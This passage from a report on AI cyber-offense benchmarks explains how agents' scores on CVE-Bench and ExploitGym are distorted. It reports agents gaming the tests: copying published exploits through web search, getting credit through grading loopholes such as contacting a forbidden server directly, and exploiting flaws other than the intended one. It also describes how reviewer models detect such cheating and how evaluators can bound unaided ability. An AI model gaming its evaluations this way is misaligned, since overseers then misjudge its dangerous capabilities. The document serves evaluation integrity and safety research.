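The difference between the columns roughly measures how much an agent would gain in a zero-day test by looking up the description. With 16 ordinary attempts, its score would rise from eight tasks to 15.

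The rewritten agent gained less, only three tasks, and with another model, Qwen3-235B, it solved 32.5% of the tasks in both settings. A leaked description may therefore distort the scores of weaker agents most, because stronger ones can find more of the flaws themselves. With only 40 tasks, a difference of two or three could also be due to chance.

A zero-day score can also include successes on flaws other than the one in the CVE. The agent AutoGPT did better without the CVE descriptions than with them, and Zhu and colleagues found that it had exploited easier flaws than the ones described. On a payroll website, for example, it got in through the login form, while the CVE concerns a different page. This shows that the agent can break into the website, but not that it could have found the flaw in the CVE.

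Some successes weren't real attacks. In one task, the agent had to make a website send a request to a forbidden server, but agents based on GPT-4o contacted the server directly and got credit. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that fixing this error lowered success rates by up to 10%, and that stricter grading of certain database attacks lowered them by up to 32.5%. The stricter grading affected only nine of the 40 tasks, or 22.5%, so the 32.5% can't be a percentage-point drop in the success rate across the whole test. Neither error involved looking anything up, so turning off the web would not have corrected the scores.

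### Flags and successes in ExploitGym

*ExploitGym*, published in May 2026, handles both agents that look up answers and agents that succeed by exploiting the wrong flaw. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent has two hours to turn a description and a proof of concept into an exploit that captures a secret flag. The test environment generates the flag, so an agent can't find it online the way it could in some Cybench challenges.

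The benchmark's builders restricted the network to an allowlist, partly for security and partly to stop agents from finding answers through web search. Agents can install packages from Ubuntu and PyPI and download the tools for building V8, but they can't access anything else online. The restriction is especially important for tasks from kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects attacks on the Linux kernel, because its entries come with working exploits and detailed write-ups. For many of the other tasks, no complete exploit may exist. This reduces the risk of copying, but some of those flaws may be impossible to exploit.

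A second agent then reads the transcript and exploit from each run that captured the flag, and rejects the run if the first agent used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the intended flaw | Successes left with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
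| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags that didn't count as successes, and Mythos Preview captured 69, mostly by exploiting a different flaw from the intended one rather than through lookups. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one while studying the code. More rarely, it decided that the intended flaw couldn't be exploited and searched the program for others.

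The 210 flags are therefore better evidence of GPT-5.5's ability to break into a program, while the 120 successes show how often it could exploit a given flaw. The extra flags don't prove that it can discover unknown flaws, because old versions of software often contain several published ones. The benchmark's builders point out that a model may already know about these published flaws.

One of GPT-5.4's successes is good evidence that it can write an exploit unaided. The flaw, in V8, was reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the allowlist should have kept the agent from looking up an exploit. The proof of concept crashed only a developer version of V8 and caused an ordinary error message in the normal version. The agent found a way to make the normal version read memory it shouldn't, extended this to reading any part of the program's memory, and then ran the program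 that prints the flag. It did this with several standard defences turned off, and failed when the builders turned them back on.

A Hacker News commenter said that the test answers OpenAI's models were looking for in the July 2026 incident were ExploitGym's, but this is weak evidence.

### Finding lookups in the transcripts

If agents had web access during a test, evaluators can read the transcripts afterwards and look for copied answers. This is slow, so CAISI has published advice based on building the automated tool that found the copied Cybench solutions:

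- Start with reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search. People can then remove the false alarms and improve the instructions.
- Have several models review each transcript independently. Disagreements show where the instructions are unclear.
- Tell the reviewers whether the agent succeeded and what the intended solution was, and give examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating.
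- Have the reviewers cite message numbers, so that people can find the passage quickly.

Clear rules for the agent also help the reviewers. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench forbade agents from looking up any further details about the vulnerability. CAISI decided this was too broad, since a human researcher would normally download and study the program's source code. The new rule allows this but still forbids looking up analyses and exploits. CAISI found that better rules led to fewer false alarms. However, the new wording may let an agent find the fix by downloading newer code, as o3 did.

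Transcript review can miss lookups. One of CAISI's methods is to flag successful solutions that differ from the intended one. This works well for tricks such as flooding a server, but a copied exploit is often the intended solution. Reviewers therefore have to check what the agent read, and they may still overlook a forum post that describes the flaw without naming it. If the search tool runs on the model provider's servers, the transcript may not contain the full text that the model received. An answer that comes from the model's training also leaves no search in the transcript.

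Other cases are hard to classify even with a complete transcript, such as when a model looks up the answer but also carries out an attack. ProjectDiscovery's *Oh My Rogue Agent* describes a model that found a challenge's source code and flag through web search, then ran its own copy of the challenge and exploited it.

*ExploitGym* tested its judges against two researchers, who examined 58 successful runs and decided whether each exploit used the intended flaw. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. This high agreement doesn't show whether the judges can detect copying. A copied exploit can also use the intended flaw, so a judge could accept every copied exploit and still agree with the researchers on all 58 runs.

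The Claude judge made two mistakes in the sample, both times accepting an exploit for an unrelated flaw. The sample contained 28 such exploits. Claude was the only judge for Mythos Preview's runs. If it made mistakes at the same rate there, about five of the 157 successes used another flaw. That would hardly change the result, though the estimate is based on only two errors.

### From lookups to a range

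Suppose an agent with web search solves 40 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that it read a published answer in 12 of the 40. Without those answers, it would have solved between 28 tasks, if it needed all 12, and 40, if it needed none.

The lower end depends on how many lookups the reviewers miss. If they catch 80% of lookups, the 12 they found imply about 15 in total (12 ÷ 0.8), so the agent solved only about 25 tasks without a lookup.

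| Share of lookups that reviewers catch | Estimated lookups | Range for unaided ability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 28 to 40 |
| 80% | 15 | 25 to 40 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 to 40 |
| 50% | 24 | 16 to 40 |

False alarms have the opposite effect. If three of the 12 are legitimate reading, nine real lookups remain. If reviewers catch 80% of real lookups, that implies about 11 in total, so the lower end rises to 29.

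Evaluators can estimate the share of lookups that reviewers catch by adding transcripts with known lookups and counting how many the reviewers flag. They can also have people read some of the runs that the reviewers passed, but a small sample isn't enough. If three of the 28 passed runs contain lookups and people read ten at random, they have about a 25% chance of finding none.

Two studies described earlier suggest that the true figure is often in the upper half of the range. Under Kouremetis and colleagues' severe instruction, clean successes rose by a little over half the number of successes that had involved cheating. With GitHub blocked, the model in Dan and colleagues' test still solved about two thirds of the tasks on which it had copied. In the example with 12 known lookups, these proportions would put the true figure at about 34 to 36 tasks. This estimate is rough because the studies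 used different tasks and counted different kinds of copying.

The range also assumes that the agent would not have solved any of the other 60 tasks without search. This is usually reasonable, but misleading pages could have caused it to fail a few that it would otherwise have solved.

### Why a rerun without search can be too low

Rerunning the 12 tasks without search is a simple way to narrow the range. If the agent solves five of them, the estimate becomes 33. But this can underestimate the agent's ability, because turning off search also removes the manuals and older research that it could fairly have used.

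Chance can also lower the result. The evaluator picked these tasks because the agent had solved them, and some of those successes may have been lucky. In Fang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws at least once in five tries, but its overall success rate of 40% means that it succeeded on only about 46% of its tries at those 13. If an evaluator had picked those flaws and had GPT-4 try each once more, it would have failed on about half, even with search still on.

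The same problem affects the last column of the ExploitGym table, because the builders turned on the defences only for tasks the agent had already solved. Some of the lost successes may be due to chance, though probably not most.

It's better to run every task several times with search and several times without. The difference between the average scores measures the whole effect of search, including the benefit of legitimate reading. If the evaluator can block the answers and leave the rest of the web available, the result will be closer to the agent's unaided ability.

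### How the errors affect decisions

#### Comparing models

Suppose the agent in the example uses model A, and an agent with model B solves 34 tasks, one of them with a lookup. Model A scores higher, 40 to 34, but if the reviewers caught every lookup, model A would have solved between 28 and 40 tasks without lookups and model B 33 or 34, so we can't tell which model is better. CAISI warns that if some models are more likely than others to ignore or exploit an unclear rule, a test will partly measure that tendency instead of ability.

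Different test conditions can cause the same problem without anyone noticing. CAISI had been running the SWE-bench Verified tests with internet access while other evaluators ran them without it. Because the benchmark's documentation gave no clear rule, CAISI learned of the difference only from the other evaluators' published transcripts. Conditions can also differ within one study. In *ExploitGym*, Claude Mythos Preview got an extra file of instructions that the other models didn't.

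#### Tracking progress

If a test uses a fixed set of old flaws and the agent can search the web, scores can rise even if models don't improve, because people keep publishing exploits and write-ups. A company that tests its models every six months might mistake this for progress. If it then turns off search and the score falls from 40 to 30, it might conclude that the new model is worse than the old one when it may not be. The company should rerun the old model without search before comparing the two.

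#### Judging whether a model is dangerous

Suppose a company has decided to add safeguards if a model can find and exploit at least 35 of the 100 flaws unaided. If the model's unaided score could be anywhere from 25 to 40, the test can't show whether it has crossed this threshold. Using 40 could lead the company to delay or restrict a model that is less capable than it seems, while using 25 could lead it to release a dangerous model without the safeguards.

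The second mistake is usually worse, so a company should conclude that a model is below the threshold only if the upper end of the range is below 35. Even then, 40 is only what the agent solved with search in one test, and it might solve more with extra time or attempts. Mythos Preview was still solving new ExploitGym tasks well after two hours when the builders allowed six hours, and GPT-4's success rate in the 2024 study more than doubled with five tries.

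To claim that a model has crossed the threshold, a company should use the lower end of the range. If the range includes the threshold, the company can treat the model as having crossed it while running a better test, such as one on flaws with no published answer.

If the threshold concerns attacks on known flaws, the company should not subtract successes that relied on looked-up exploits from the score of 40, because an attacker could look up the same exploits. It should still subtract successes that came from grading errors, since those would not work against a real target.

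### What a report should state

Readers can interpret a score only if they know what the agent could read. The 2025 CVE-Bench paper doesn't state whether the agents could reach the web, so readers can't tell whether lookups contributed to the 13% score in the zero-day setting. The ExploitGym report is much better here because it describes the allowlist and gives both the flags and the successes.

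A report on a test that uses real vulnerabilities should include:

- **The claim:** whether the test is about discovering unknown flaws, exploiting newly announced ones or attacking systems that nobody has updated.
- **The dates:** the model's knowledge cutoff, the first public trace of each flaw, the information cutoff and the day of the test.
- **The information provided:** whether the agent got the source code, a description, a proof of concept or the patch.
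- **The network:** which sites the agent could reach, which search tools it had, including any run by the model's provider, and how the evaluator enforced the limits.
- **The rules:** the exact wording of any instruction about looking things up.
- **The effort:** the number of attempts, the time limit, and whether the model's safeguards and the target's defences were on.
- **The review:** what counted as a lookup, how many the reviewers found, and what share they probably missed.
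- **The results:** the score with lookups, the score without them, and the results of any reruns.

CAISI also recommends publishing transcripts, or at least those for a representative part of the test. SWE-bench's public transcripts let others measure how much the leaked code history affected its results. But a later agent could find the answer in a published transcript of a successful attack. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers could share solutions only on request, and evaluators could do the same with these transcripts.

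For the example above, a short statement might read: "The agent solved 40 of 100 tasks with open web search and one attempt at each. Reviewers found that it had read a published answer in 12 of those 40, and we estimate that they caught 80% of such cases. Without published answers, it would probably have solved between 25 and 40."
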